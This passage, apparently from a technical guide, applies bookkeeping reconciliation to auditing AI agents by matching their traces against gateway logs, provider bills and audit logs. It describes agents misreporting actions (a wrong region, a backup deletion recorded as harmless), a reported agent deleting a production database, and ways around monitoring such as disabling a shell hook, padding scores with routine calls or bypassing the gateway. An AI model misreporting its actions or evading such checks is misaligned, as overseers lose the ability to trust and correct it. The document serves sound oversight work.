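Normalising can also make two different values equal. JCS stores numbers in a format that is exact only for whole numbers up to about nine quadrillion, and it requires senders to write larger ones as text. If a program instead passes message numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 as ordinary numbers, both become 9007199254740992, and the comparison reports a match between two different messages.

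**Fields to ignore** are those that cannot change what the action does, such as a request ID that the gateway replaces or a retry counter. The safest way to exclude a field is to specify its exact location. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the replies of language model services, removes the field holding its own signature data before hashing a reply, but only at the top level. A field with the same name deeper in the reply is still hashed.

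Dai and colleagues had to write rules like this to compare harness records with an outside ledger. Their software tries an exact match, then a match that allows for escaped characters, then one that ignores differences in spacing. In one test, it still failed to report four altered tool outputs, because the test relied on an exact match and the ledger kept line endings that the harness had stripped. One harness cut long outputs at 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full text in its record. It also repaired malformed JSON that the model had produced. The researchers exempted these differences because they are not signs of tampering.

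The researchers defined every exemption by an entry's position or structure, never by its wording. An early draft exempted any block containing one harness's standard error messages, but they dropped that exemption because a dishonest writer could quote such a message to hide something. Structural exemptions can also hide false entries. In one test, the researchers added a copy of a test result with FAILED changed to PASSED. The software noticed the copy, but the exemption for shortened outputs suppressed the finding.

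**Numeric tolerances** suit measured or rounded quantities, such as file sizes, durations, map coordinates and token counts. The limit should come from a known source of error. A harness that rounds sizes to a tenth of a megabyte can be wrong by at most 0.05 MB, so the two sizes in the table agree. A larger allowance would let a different attachment pass as a match without accounting for any more rounding.

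Free text needs judgement when one record holds a changed or shortened version of the text in the other. Software can settle some cases, for instance by checking that the gateway's text is the trace's text followed by the firm's usual footer. If the harness saved only a summary, a person or another language model has to decide whether it is fair. Similarity scores are unreliable here because "We can refund up to 500" and "We can refund up to 5000" are almost the same string, although the second promises ten times as much.

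### Hidden and hashed fields

Logs often omit private data, which can make two records look more alike than they are. If both records replace the recipient with the word REDACTED, a simple program will find two equal strings and count an agreement. A comparison therefore needs a third outcome, "unknown", besides "agrees" and "differs". In the scoring method, an unknown field neither raises nor lowers the score.

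A partly hidden field can still help to match records. Card records often keep only the last four digits of the card number, and an unrelated card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing them. Among 2,000 unrelated cards, the chance that at least one has the same four digits is about 18%. The digits help to choose between a few candidates but don't prove that two payments used the same card.

Hashing hides a value but still allows a test for equality, as with the attachment fingerprints in the earlier email example. However, hashes don't show how close two values are. The hashes of 1.0 and 1, or of a message with and without a footer, differ as much as those of two unrelated texts. All writers therefore have to normalise a field by the same rules before hashing it. Even a line break at the end of the text changes the hash. *DFAH-Bench* has one set of results in which the hashed text ends with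 a line break and another in which it doesn't, and it does not compare hashes between the two sets.

Three further choices affect whether hashed records can match:

- Hashing each field separately shows which field differs. A single hash of all the arguments would differ because of a request ID that nobody cares about, and the reader couldn't tell.
- Adding a fresh random value to each hash protects privacy but makes the two records impossible to compare, unless each writer also stores its random value.
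- Plain hashes of short values are easy to reverse. Anyone can hash all 10,000 possible four-digit staff numbers and look up the answer. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this, but both writers then need the same key.

### Three taps on one agent

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a reconciler that applies several of these comparisons. Vispute and Kadam, who both work at Oracle, use the example of an agent that investigates database faults. The agent writes an Agent Execution Record, which lists its tool calls along with its purpose for each step, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. Vispute and Kadam accept that the agent may make up its stated reasons afterward, but other software can check the tool calls.

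They collect independent evidence at three points:

1. A proxy wraps each MCP server and logs every request and response.
2. A hook in the command shell logs each command, its arguments, the time and the process number before the command runs.
3. A background program watches the agent's working folders and logs every file that something creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. When a session ends, a script compares them with the agent's record. A logged call missing from the record counts as hidden, and a recorded call missing from the logs counts as fabricated. For calls that appear in both, the script checks that the tool name is the same and that the recorded input matches the request sent.

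The input check matters because the agent in their own deployment reported a search in the Montreal region but sent a request for the Ashburn region. The call existed and used the right tool, and the agent's account read well, but the region argument was wrong.

The agent's own team would normally run all three taps, so the taps have the same weakness as a gateway run by that team. The shell hook logs the command that starts a Python program but not the network requests the program then makes. Vispute and Kadam claim that the agent can't disable the hook. In an ordinary Bash shell, however, a single command removes this kind of hook until the shell exits, and the log would show that command but nothing the shell ran afterward.

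They also don't explain how the script determines whether two inputs match. In one of their sample files Ashburn appears as us-ashburn-1, so a strict comparison with "Ashburn" would report a false difference. A list of equivalent names would solve this, while a similarity threshold could match two different regions that have similar codes. The design lets a firm redact individual fields in records it keeps, so the script should run before anyone removes private fields.

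The reconciler gives each session a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Its components are the shares of MCP calls and shell commands covered, and the rates of matching tool names, fabricated calls and hidden calls. Vispute and Kadam give no formula for combining them. None of the listed components measures whether inputs match, so a session with only the Montreal error would still score perfectly on all of them.

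Vispute and Kadam report no measured results for the reconciler. They plan to compute the average score over many investigations, count each type of mismatch (including mismatched inputs), and test whether longer investigations score lower. Their only figures, which they call preliminary, compare storage needs for an invented ten-step investigation.

### How 0.995 can hide the call that mattered

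Suppose a firm scores each run by the share of calls that match in every field. In two hypothetical runs, a maintenance agent makes 200 calls, nearly all of them to read logs.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 200 | 200 |
| Calls that match in every field | 199 | 199 |
| The remaining call | A log search, recorded with a limit of 50 lines and sent with 100 | A deletion of backups, recorded for the test region and sent to the production region |
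| Score | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Run A needs a small fix to how the harness records its settings. In Run B, the agent deleted the firm's backups, but the record lists a harmless location for the deletion.

Other formulas would be no better. If each call has five fields and the firm counts matching fields, Run B matches on 999 of 1,000 and scores 0.999. If the firm uses only the components that Vispute and Kadam list, Run B scores 1, since both records contain the deletion and name the same tool.

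A pass mark makes the problem worse, because the effect of one mismatch depends on the length of the run. With n calls and one mismatch, the score is 1 − 1/n. A firm that passes anything at 0.99 or above would accept one wrong call in any run of 100 calls or more, whatever that call did. But it would reject a run of 20 calls with one harmless difference, which scores 0.95. An agent that makes many routine calls can therefore make a serious error and still pass, and one that wanted to hide a deletion could raise its score by reading more logs.

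A bookkeeper who has matched 199 of 200 payments can see from the amount column how large the last one is. An agent's record has no such column. A firm can partly replace it by naming the kinds of call that must always match, such as deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to access rights, and testing them separately. Run B contains one deletion, and it does not match, so the firm would look into that call whatever the overall score was. It would still have to decide how urgently to treat everything else.

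The overall score is more useful for comparing many runs of the same agent. If the average falls from 0.999 to 0.97 on the day of a software update, the update probably changed how the harness records some field. The firm can find and correct the change before it has to explain thousands of separate breaks.

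## How long may one record wait for its counterpart?

In the lamp example, the sale appears in the shop's ledger on Monday, but the deposit doesn't appear on the bank statement until Wednesday. A clerk who compares the records on Tuesday finds a sale without a deposit, although nothing has gone wrong. A reconciliation system therefore needs a matching window, which is a limit on how long an entry may wait for its counterpart before the firm treats it as unmatched.

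### Why a payment has several dates

Each step of the lamp sale has a date: authorisation (the customer's bank approves the purchase), clearing (the card network passes on the details), settlement (the banks pay each other) and posting (the deposit reaches the shop's account).

Card networks limit the time between authorisation and clearing. According to Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023), most in-person purchases must clear within five calendar days of authorisation, and purchases that a customer makes online within ten. Hotels, cruise lines and car rental firms that authorise an estimated amount get 30 days. Visa's network also includes an expected clearing date in its reply to each authorisation, so the deadline is part of the record.

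Cut-off times decide which day's batch a sale joins. Moov's *Card settlement timing* gives 2 a.m. Eastern Time for Mastercard and 6 a.m. for Visa. A Mastercard sale at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday misses Monday's batch and reaches the merchant's balance on Wednesday, while a Visa sale at the same time arrives on Tuesday. Moov deducts refunds immediately, so a withdrawal early on Wednesday combines Monday's sales with refunds from the previous 24 hours. Some sales never get a counterpart. At the Australian bank Westpac, a sale that the merchant cancels before the cut-off doesn't appear on the merchant's statement (*Transaction settlement*).

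Weekends complicate the wait because firms count days differently. Stripe's *Balances and settlement time* distinguishes three methods. With a two-day delay, a Saturday sale is due to settle on Monday in calendar days and on Wednesday in business days. The third method counts Saturday as day 0 and Monday as day 1, so the sale is due to settle on Tuesday.

Because the delays differ so much, teams set a window for each processor. Bisen's *Building a payment reconciliation engine that catches every penny* describes a system that allows two business days for Stripe, the same day for ordinary bank transfers and five business days for international ones. Bisen also expects Stripe's money on the bank statement within three calendar days, but a Friday sale that settles in two business days is due on Tuesday, four calendar days later. A program that applied the three-day limit would therefore raise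 a false alarm for every Friday sale.

A firm can avoid that mistake because the dates are public. The Federal Reserve's *FedACH Processing Schedule* lists when American bank transfers settle, to the minute. If a file arrives by 10:30 a.m., its same-day transfers settle at 1 p.m., and the rest settle at 8:30 a.m. on the next banking day or a later one.

### From expected to matched, or to a break

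When a sale enters the payments software Hyperswitch, the software creates a transaction in a state called Expected, which means that only one side has been recorded so far. If the bank's entry arrives and everything agrees, the transaction moves to Posted, Hyperswitch's name for matched. If the amounts differ, it moves to a mismatch state, though a second instalment may still make up a shortfall.

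If no counterpart arrives within a limit that the firm sets, such as three days, the screen marks the transaction as Missing. According to Hyperswitch's *Statuses in Reconciliation*, this is an alert based on the transaction's age, and the stored state remains Expected. This seems sensible because if the firm learns that a processor needs four days, it can change the limit and the alerts will update automatically. A late deposit can also complete the match without anyone having to reverse an earlier decision.

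A missing counterpart is expected until the window closes and overdue afterwards. It becomes a break if the firm reruns its matching rules on up-to-date copies of both records and still doesn't find it. A pair whose fields disagree can be a break long before the window closes, provided no further entries are due.

The bank's entry can also arrive before the shop's. Hyperswitch keeps such an entry as an exception, which an operator can later link to the right transaction.

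Staff can end a wait by hand, either by voiding a test order that will never settle or by choosing "Mark as received" when they have checked the money themselves, as with a cash deposit that produces no file. Hyperswitch's *Resolution Strategies for 'Expected' Exceptions* explains that "Mark as received" makes the software generate the missing entry. The firm has then written both sides of the match, so an auditor would want to be able to tell these entries from the bank's own.

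Ageing means sorting open entries by how long they have waited. Oracle's *Troubleshooting Reconciliation Issues* says that, in one product, an age of eight days or more may be a sign that settlement has stalled. If a firm has 295 open entries less than three days old and five more than two weeks old, the five deserve attention first, even if they involve less money. If 200 entries from the same processor become overdue on the same morning, the most likely cause is one lost file.

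### A matched payment can still come back

A matched payment can still be reversed. A customer generally has up to 120 days from the transaction to dispute a card payment, and up to 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, according to Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*. If the customer's bank then takes the money back, the result is a chargeback.

Bank transfers have their own time limits. Nacha, which writes the rules for American ACH transfers, gives an example in *Which 60 Days is It?*. A gym takes 50 dollars from a customer's account without permission on the seventh of each month from January to June, and the customer complains on 5 July. The customer's bank can return only the debits that settled in the previous 60 days, so it recovers 100 dollars, the payments for May and June.

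A firm can't wait 120 days to call a sale matched, so it closes the entry when the deposit arrives and treats a later chargeback as a new event. For the lamp, the chargeback would be a new ledger entry of −80.00 that refers to order 1047 and must be matched to its own counterpart in the processor's report. The matching window therefore doesn't measure how long a payment can still be reversed.

### Agents have no settlement calendar

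The expected state works almost the same way for agents. When the harness records a tool call, the reconciliation program can open an expectation, and the matching entry in the gateway's log closes it. A gateway normally writes that entry within seconds.

Logs from outside services take longer to appear, and providers make few guarantees about timing. Google lists typical delays for its office software logs: a couple of minutes for Gmail, tens of minutes and sometimes a couple of hours for Calendar, and up to a few hours for logins. It warns that some events may take longer and that a few may never appear. Microsoft puts the usual delay for services such as Exchange and Teams at 60 to 90 minutes but commits to no specific time, according to a statement quoted in *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*.

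A firm therefore has to measure the delays itself. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, did this for CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its cloud services. Amazon's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes, without a guarantee. Cox compared the time of each event in a week of his own company's events with when Amazon wrote the file containing it. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found nothing unusual about the events that took hours.

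He also found that events are delivered more slowly in quiet accounts. In the company's busiest region the average delay was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in a region with little activity nearly every event took five minutes. Cox suggests that the service starts a five-minute timer at the first event and delivers all the events collected when the timer ends, so a lone event waits the full time. If he is right, records from an agent that makes three calls a day will typically take longer to arrive than records from one that makes thousands. These figures come from one company, so another firm shouldn't copy them without checking its own delays.

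A firm can set its own windows by measuring how long the second entry took to become readable in every matched pair for a given tool. It should keep searching for matches well after the window closes, because otherwise the slowest pairs are left out and the tool looks faster than it is. Two machines' clocks may also disagree by a few seconds, which can distort short delays or even make them negative.

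Delays are hardest to measure for rarely used tools. A firm needs well over 10,000 calls to learn much about the slowest one in 10,000, and a tool that an agent uses 50 times a day takes 200 days to reach even 10,000. A tool for deleting backups would probably be in this group. For such tools the firm has to start with a guess at the time limit and decide whether it would rather set it too short or too long.

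### Actions that finish later

Some actions take a long time by design. Suppose an agent asks a mail tool at 16:00 on a Friday to send a message at 09:00 on Monday. The gateway logs the request at once, but the mail service can't log a delivery for another 65 hours. The call therefore needs two expectations, one for the gateway's entry and one for the delivery. The harness can copy the scheduled time from the call's arguments so that the delivery's window starts on Monday morning. The scheduled time then resembles the clearing date that Visa's network attaches to an authorisation.

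A firm can quickly check that a queued job has started, but it can't predict when the job will end. For example, in the log for Takeout, Google's tool for exporting a user's data, the entry for the start of an export appears almost immediately, while the entry for its end can take many days if the export is large.

Human approvals are less predictable still, since a manager may answer in a minute or be away on holiday. Past delays are a poor guide, but the firm can set its own deadline, for instance by cancelling any request still unanswered after two days. The cancellation closes the expectation, much as a void does for a test order. A call that never received a reply also stays in the expected state, because only the outside record can show whether the call took effect.

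An agent's action can also fail or be reversed after its record has been matched. A mail server that can't reach the recipient may keep trying for days before it reports a bounce, and a programmer may revert an agent's code change a month after it went in. In both cases the original match stands, because the agent did send the email and did change the code. The bounce or the revert is a new event, like a chargeback, and the firm needs an identifier to link it to the original. A bounce notice often includes the original Message-ID, and a revert usually names the change it reverses. Card schemes set a deadline for most disputes, but code can be reverted at any time. A firm that counts finished work from the trace alone will keep counting the reverted change.

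Sometimes the trace arrives after the gateway entries. If a harness exports its trace only when a run ends, a two-hour run can leave two hours of gateway entries unmatched. These entries also need a window, counted from the end of the run. A firm should keep it short, because an action that the trace omits also appears at first as an unmatched gateway entry.

### Choosing a window for a million actions

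In a constructed example, a firm's agents take one million actions a day, and all of them should appear in a gateway's log. The firm has measured that 99.5% of the gateway's entries become available within 40 seconds and 99.99% within ten minutes. If F(w) is the share that arrives within a window w, the number of false alarms a day is

1,000,000 × (1 − F(w))

Suppose also that 20 actions a day really have no gateway entry. The last row assumes that the agents work at a steady pace around the clock.

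| | Window of 40 seconds | Window of ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that arrive in time | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| False alarms a day | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 20 of 5,020 (0.4%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |
| Actions taken before an alarm | about 460 | about 6,900 |

Nobody can carefully examine 5,000 alarms a day. At two minutes each, they would take 167 hours, while the 100 would take a little over three. With Cox's figures, the ten-minute window would do somewhat worse, producing up to 333 false alarms a day.

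With the longer window, the firm learns of each real problem 9 minutes and 20 seconds later. This hardly matters for a ticket that an agent failed to close, but an agent stuck in a loop, sending one unlogged email a second, would send another 560 in that time.

The firm can set different windows for different kinds of action. Suppose 2,000 of the million actions are deletions or changes to access rights, and their entries arrive as quickly as the others. A 40-second window for these produces ten false alarms a day, and a ten-minute window for the rest produces about 100. The firm can also have a program, instead of a person, respond when the short window expires. Of the 5,000 entries that are late at 40 seconds, 4,900 arrive within ten minutes, so a program that checks again would clear nearly all of them.

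The daily averages are accurate only if late entries are scattered through the day, but an outage makes many entries late at once. If the gateway's log stops arriving for an hour, nearly 35,000 actions pass the ten-minute limit before it resumes. One alarm about the missing log would be far more useful than an alarm for each action.

### How often should a firm compare?

A short window achieves little if the firm rarely checks for missing entries. If a program runs every C hours with a window of w hours, a missing entry can go unnoticed for up to C + w hours, and for C/2 + w hours on average. With a ten-minute window and one run a day, the average is 12 hours and 10 minutes. With one run a month, it is about 15 days.

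Regulators accept a daily cycle for customers' money. The British rules described earlier require a comparison on each "reconciliation day", which FCA (2025) defines to exclude weekends, Good Friday and bank holidays. A firm that reconciles on the Thursday before Easter need not do so again until Tuesday. It may still choose to, as the law firm CMS points out in *FCA strengthens safeguarding regime for payments and e-money firms*.

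Checking daily is tolerable because payments are slow and often reversible. A merchant can cancel a card sale before the cut-off and refund it afterwards, and a bank can return an unauthorised debit within 60 days. When a daily check finds a mistake, somebody can often still correct it.

An agent's action may take effect at once. Jeremy Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, says a coding agent deleted his firm's production database and its backups with a single call. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* adds that the company eventually recovered the data, but advises caution because part of the account comes from the chatbot.

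The case is a poor argument for replacing a monthly cycle with a faster one, because a 40-second window would have been too slow to stop the deletion. The agent's trace and the cloud provider's log would probably both have shown the call, so even an instant comparison might have found no break. The firm needed a control that acts before the call, such as a credential that can't delete backups or an approval step.

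Faster matching helps most when harm grows with time. If an agent makes a folder of customer files public and its trace omits the change, more people may see the files every hour until someone closes the folder. The same goes for an unlogged job that runs every hour. In these cases it is worth matching records within 10 minutes instead of 12 hours, but a wrong label on an old ticket can wait until morning.

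Periodic matching also has advantages. Most late entries have arrived by the time a nightly run starts, so it raises fewer false alarms. It can match a group, such as a call and the 200 messages it caused, once the whole group is present. Anyone can repeat the run on the same files and get the same result, which is harder with a live stream. Some records aren't available for immediate matching anyway. For example, many of Google's summary reports take one to three days to appear.

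But the runs should overlap. If an agent acts ten seconds before midnight and the gateway's entry arrives 13 seconds later, a program that compares one calendar day at a time reports both records as unmatched. At a million actions a day, a 13-second delay would split about 150 pairs every night. *Payment Reconciliation at Scale* (2026), an engineer's account of a system at a cryptocurrency exchange, describes runs that each look back five business days and match everything in that period again. The repeated computing is a small burden compared with losing track of a transaction for a week. An entry that is still unmatched after five business days falls outside the period the next run covers, so the firm also has to carry open entries forward and keep tracking how long they have been open.

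A firm could therefore match deletions, access changes and messages to outsiders continuously, and compare everything again each night. It can't leave too long between these full comparisons, because outside records expire. Google keeps most of its logs for six months, but keeps email log search data for only 30 days. A firm that waited until 1 April to reconcile March could no longer search the email logs for 1 March.

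## What shows that the outside record is itself complete?

Matching treats the outside record as the standard. If an agent sends an email that appears in neither its trace nor the gateway's log, the two records match and nobody looks further. A bookkeeper runs a similar risk with a bank statement, but can check the statement on its own before comparing it with the ledger.

### The sum inside a bank statement

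A bank statement gives the opening balance for a period, every payment in or out, and the closing balance. This made-up example covers June.

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Opening balance, 1 June | 500.00 |
| 3 June, customer payment | +200.00 |
| 12 June, rent | −150.00 |
| 20 June, supplier | −75.00 |
| Closing balance, 30 June | 475.00 |

The figures have to satisfy one equation:

opening balance + sum of the lines = closing balance

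Here, 500.00 + 200.00 − 150.00 − 75.00 = 475.00. If a faulty download loses the rent line, the remaining lines add up to 625.00 instead, and the bookkeeper knows that outgoing payments worth 150.00 are missing. July's statement must open at 475.00, so the bookkeeper can usually detect a missing statement too.

The equation works because an account's balance changes only when the bank posts an amount to it. The equation can still hold if two missing lines cancel out, as two omissions in a ledger can, or if the bank sent the 75.00 to the wrong supplier.

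The equation also doesn't cover anything that never reached the bank. If a cashier sells a lamp for cash, keeps the money and doesn't ring up the sale, the statement and the ledger will each still add up, and they will agree with each other.

### An email log has nothing to add up

The next table is a constructed gateway log from which someone has deleted one row.

| Time | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
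| 09:02 | Ana | Order shipped |
| 09:05 | Ben | Invoice 311 |
| 09:14 | Cara | Order shipped |
| 09:20 | Dan | Reminder |

The missing row recorded an email at 09:11 that sent a customer list to an outside address. Nothing in the other four rows shows that a row is missing. Sending an email doesn't draw down a balance, so the log has no opening and closing figures for the rows to account for. The nine minutes between Ben's email and Cara's are slightly longer than the other intervals, but gaps like that are normal for an agent that answers customers.

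Adding more columns wouldn't show that the record is complete. As Zhao and colleagues put it, "No field reveals an event that was never written." Signatures and hash chains have the same limit, as explained earlier.

### How an ACH file checks itself

Payments teams also handle lists that have no balances. When an American firm pays its staff through the ACH network, it sends its bank a file of payment instructions, and a lost line would leave an employee unpaid. Each batch in the file therefore ends with a control record. According to Nacha's *ACH File Details*, this record contains the number of entries (including any supplementary lines), the total debits, the total credits, and a figure called the entry hash.

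The entry hash is the sum of the receiving banks' routing numbers, the codes that identify American banks, using the first eight digits of each. Unlike the fingerprints discussed earlier, it involves only addition. The total has no use except as a check. The bank that receives the file can add the codes again and see whether the totals match. Here is a small payroll batch with invented codes.

| Receiving bank | Credit |
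|---|---|
| 07100345 | 1,850.00 |
| 12200678 | 2,100.00 |
| 03100912 | 1,640.00 |
| **Control record:** 3 entries, hash 0022401935 | 5,590.00 |

The hash is 7,100,345 + 12,200,678 + 3,100,912 = 22,401,935, padded with zeros to fill a ten-digit field. If a program loses the second entry, the count falls to 2, the credits to 3,490.00 and the hash to 10,201,257. If an error changes the last bank code to 03100921, the count and the credits stay the same but the hash is 9 too high.

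With more entries, the sum can exceed its ten-digit field. A thousand payments to the second bank would give 12,200,678,000, and the record would keep only the last ten digits, 2200678000. Amegy Bank's *General import requirements for NACHA files* lists this truncated sum and the count among the values that the bank's software checks when a customer uploads a file. The file ends with another control record, which gives the number of batches and the sums of their counts, totals and hashes, so a lost batch can be detected too.

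The count and the hash can reveal a missing entry even if it carries no money. A firm may send a zero-dollar test entry before its first real payment to an account. Losing that entry wouldn't change the credit total, but it would change the count and the hash. The same is true of a record of an email or a closed ticket, which has no dollar amount either.

Some errors pass all four checks. Every total stays the same if two employees' amounts are swapped, or if a program enters the wrong account number at the right bank. A thief who deletes an entry can also recalculate the control record, because the calculation doesn't use a secret key. For that reason, the format has an optional field for an authentication code made with one.

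An employee whom the payroll software left out would also go unnoticed, because the software calculates the control record from the entries it has written. The control record can show that the whole file arrived, but the firm needs to compare the file with its list of employees to find out whether anyone was left out.

A gateway could attach a control record to its own log. If the log shows that an agent closed tickets 88, 91 and 104, the record would give a count of 3 and a hash total of 283, the sum of the ticket numbers. For emails, the gateway could add up numbers derived from each message's recipient and text. An auditor could then detect an export that a software limit cut off at 1,000 rows. But if the gateway calculates the totals at the end of the month, after someone has deleted the 09:11 email, they will match the shortened log. The gateway therefore has to send the totals, soon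 after the events, to someone who can't change the log.

### Numbering every call

A gateway can also number each call in sequence. If the four emails above were numbered 4411, 4412, 4414 and 4415, the missing 4413 would show that there was a fifth, though not who received it.

The gateway must number each call when it arrives. If it numbers only the rows it writes, a failed write leaves no gap. The series must also have no gaps from other causes. Nacha's *ACH File Overview* requires the trace numbers in a batch to be ascending, "although not necessarily consecutive", so a gap there doesn't show that an entry is missing. If the gateway abandons a call after numbering it, it should record the number as void, just as a careful firm keeps its spoiled cheques.

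*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes numbering of this kind for groups of agents that may try to mislead an investigator. Recorders outside the agents' control log five channels: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task handoffs. Each channel has its own number series, so a gap in one shows what kind of event is missing. When the next entry arrives, it reveals the gap and triggers an alarm, and the system can then hold a pending action until a person approves it.

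*HANSARD* describes an architecture and reports no tests. Sardianos and colleagues also leave open whether a firm could afford the recording at full production volume. They say an agent can't bypass the five points "without failing to act at all", which seems too strong. If a tool call starts a script that opens 35 connections, the recorder numbers the call but not the connections. They accept that a channel without a recorder leaves no gap to find. They ask whoever deploys the agents to publish a list of the channels that have recorders, and the known ones that don't, before the agents start work. An investigator can then tell whether evidence has gone missing or nobody arranged to collect it.

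Numbering is less useful when an auditor asks for only part of a log. If a gateway uses one series for all its agents, the entries for one agent might be numbered 4411, 4415 and 4420, and the auditor can't tell whether the numbers in between belong to other agents or to entries that were left out. Giving each agent its own series solves this.

*Notarized Agents* discusses the same problem for public logs of receipts. When an owner asks for all the receipts from one agent, the log could return ten although it holds twenty, and each of the ten would pass every cryptographic check. The log's operator may be hiding the others, the search index may not cover them, or they may be in a different log. The paper lists three remedies:

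- The log signs a statement that its answer is exhaustive as of a given log size.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it, which is expensive but leaves the operator no chance to filter the results.
- Services send every receipt to several independent logs, and the owner asks all of them.

The paper's own protocol doesn't yet include any of these guarantees. The signed statement would still be only the operator's claim, but if a missing receipt turned up later, the owner could use it to prove the statement false.

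An auditor can't tell from the entry numbers that the latest entries are missing, because no later entry follows the gap. If someone deletes entries 4416 to 4420 from the end of the log, it appears to end at 4415. A gateway can guard against this by writing an entry with the latest number every minute, even when no agent is active. An auditor would then notice the missing minutes.

A dishonest gateway team could also delete entry 4413 and renumber everything after it. That is harder to hide if the gateway returns each entry's number with its reply and the harness saves these original numbers in the trace.

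### Exchanging counts

The harness can count the calls it sends to the gateway, and the gateway can count the calls it receives. If they exchange counts at the end of every hour, neither can later shorten its log undetected, because the other already has the earlier count. The counts reveal very little about the calls, which may matter if the gateway belongs to another company. Sending a count even when it is zero is useful, because a missing count may then mean that recording has stopped.

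Calls near the end of an hour cause small differences between the hourly counts of the harness and the gateway. If a call leaves the harness at 10:59:59 and reaches the gateway at 11:00:01, the harness might count 148 calls for the hour ending at 11:00 and the gateway 147. In the next hour the harness counts 160 and the gateway 161, so both running totals are 308. If the gateway had lost the call, its running total would have stayed one behind.

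Comparing totals is quick, but it can't replace matching line by line, because totals can agree even when the records differ. In a hypothetical example, an agent's trace and the gateway's log each list 212 emails for a day, but only 211 match. The trace also lists an apology to a customer that failed before it reached the gateway, and the log includes a price list sent to a competitor, which the harness never recorded.

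In general, if x emails appear only in the gateway's log and y only in the trace, then

gateway count − trace count = x − y

so the counts agree whenever x and y are equal, whether both are 0 or both are 50. A difference of 1 could likewise mean one missing entry or many.

A hash total would usually catch the two odd emails, because their recipients and texts differ, which would make the sums differ. The firm would then know that the logs disagree but not where. It could compare sums for each hour, then match the emails from any hour where the sums differ. Both sides must first normalise the fields in the same way.

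### Comparing a system before and after

A shop that suspects its cashier of leaving sales unrecorded can count the lamps on the shelf. Opening stock plus deliveries minus recorded sales should equal the count, and an unrecorded sale of one lamp leaves the count one short. A firm can run the same check on anything an agent adds or removes, such as files, user accounts or rows in a database.

Suppose a customer table has 4,310 rows at 09:00. By 10:00 the gateway has logged 25 new rows and 12 deletions, so the table should have 4,323 rows, but it has 4,321. The simplest explanations are that the log is missing two deletions or that two of the new rows were never saved. The equation is the same as a bank statement's, with rows in place of money. Like the snapshots described earlier, the row count can expose changes that never passed through the gateway.

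Editing a row doesn't change the number of rows, so the firm should also compare the contents, for example by storing a fingerprint of each row. Even then, the comparison misses anything an agent does and undoes between snapshots. An agent could create a user account at 09:10, use it to download files and delete it at 09:40, and the list of accounts would be the same in both snapshots. Actions that only read data or send messages may leave no change. If colleagues and other programs also use the table, the log has to include their changes too, or the equation will fail even when every agent action was logged.

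Dai and colleagues point out a similar limit in their tests of coding agents. Their auditors received the output of a failing test from before each run and a list of the changes to the code at the end. These showed the original fault and the resulting code, but "not what happened in between".

### The bill as an outside count

Sellers' records of what they sell can reveal use that the buyer never recorded. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed that the accounts for computer time were off by 75 cents. He traced the error to an unauthorised user who had used about nine seconds of it, then spent more than six months tracking the intruder. A West German official later announced the arrest of three hackers who had allegedly sold military passwords to the Soviets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared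 Spy Ring*.

The provider of an agent's language model charges for its use, so the provider's usage report is an outside count of model calls. Suppose a day's trace contains 1,930 calls and the report lists 1,942. The extra twelve might come from a subagent whose transcript nobody loaded, or from a thief using the firm's access key. The harness may also have discarded some replies. Dai and colleagues found a harness that refuses any reply containing several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the refusal, although a provider would normally charge for that reply. The firm should give each agent its own key so that it can tell which agent the extra calls belong to.

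A firm can also match calls one by one with any copies the provider keeps. Dai and colleagues did this for one set of runs, and all 708 copies were identical to those in their own outside ledger.

A provider has a financial reason to overstate usage, so its bill is unlikely to leave out calls that it could charge for. If the trace accounts for the whole bill, the firm has fairly good evidence that nobody made further calls with that key. If the bill is higher than the trace suggests, the trace may be missing entries or the provider may have overcharged.

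Token counts are especially hard to check. *Token Inflation* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which shows customers a short summary of the reasoning by its o1 and o3 models but charges for all of it. The paper attacked three proposed methods of auditing token counts and found ways a dishonest provider could inflate the numbers without detection. It concludes that more openness isn't enough while the provider controls the evidence. Counting calls is safer when the harness sends every request itself, but *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that services that run agents on the customer's behalf could also inflate the number of hidden calls.

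The model provider's bill is also only indirectly related to the agent's actions. One model call may request five emails, or none. The bill from a mail service that charges per message gives a better count of emails, but a service that doesn't charge for deletions won't include them in its bill.

### Actions that reach neither record

Suppose an agent's computer still holds an old password for the firm's website. The agent runs a script that logs in directly and lowers a price. The trace shows that a script ran, but not what it did to the website. The call never reaches the gateway, so there is no gap in the numbers and no difference in the counts. The website doesn't charge for price changes, so no bill would show it either. The firm would find the change only by checking the website itself, and it would first have to suspect that the agent had access.

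The firm has to close the routes that bypass the gateway, because better logging there can't capture traffic that never passes through it. Dai and colleagues did so in 84 of their runs by confining each run to an isolated network whose only exit was the program that logged the agent's traffic. No outside connection succeeded in any of these runs. Such isolation is practical for an agent that edits code in a sandbox but much harder for an assistant on an employee's laptop, because the assistant needs a browser and shares the employee's passwords.

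A firm can test its own arrangement by running a harmless program on the agent's machine that tries to reach an outside server without going through the gateway. If the program succeeds, an agent could use the same route.

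## What should happen to records that do not match?

After the matching rules have run and the window has closed, a payments team puts the remaining breaks in a queue, where each one gets a suspected cause, a person responsible for it and eventually a decision. A firm that reconciles its agents' actions also needs a queue, but it can't simply copy the payments version. Payments teams rank breaks by money and can usually correct a mistake with another payment, while most agent actions have no amount and many can't be reversed.

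### Working through a payments queue

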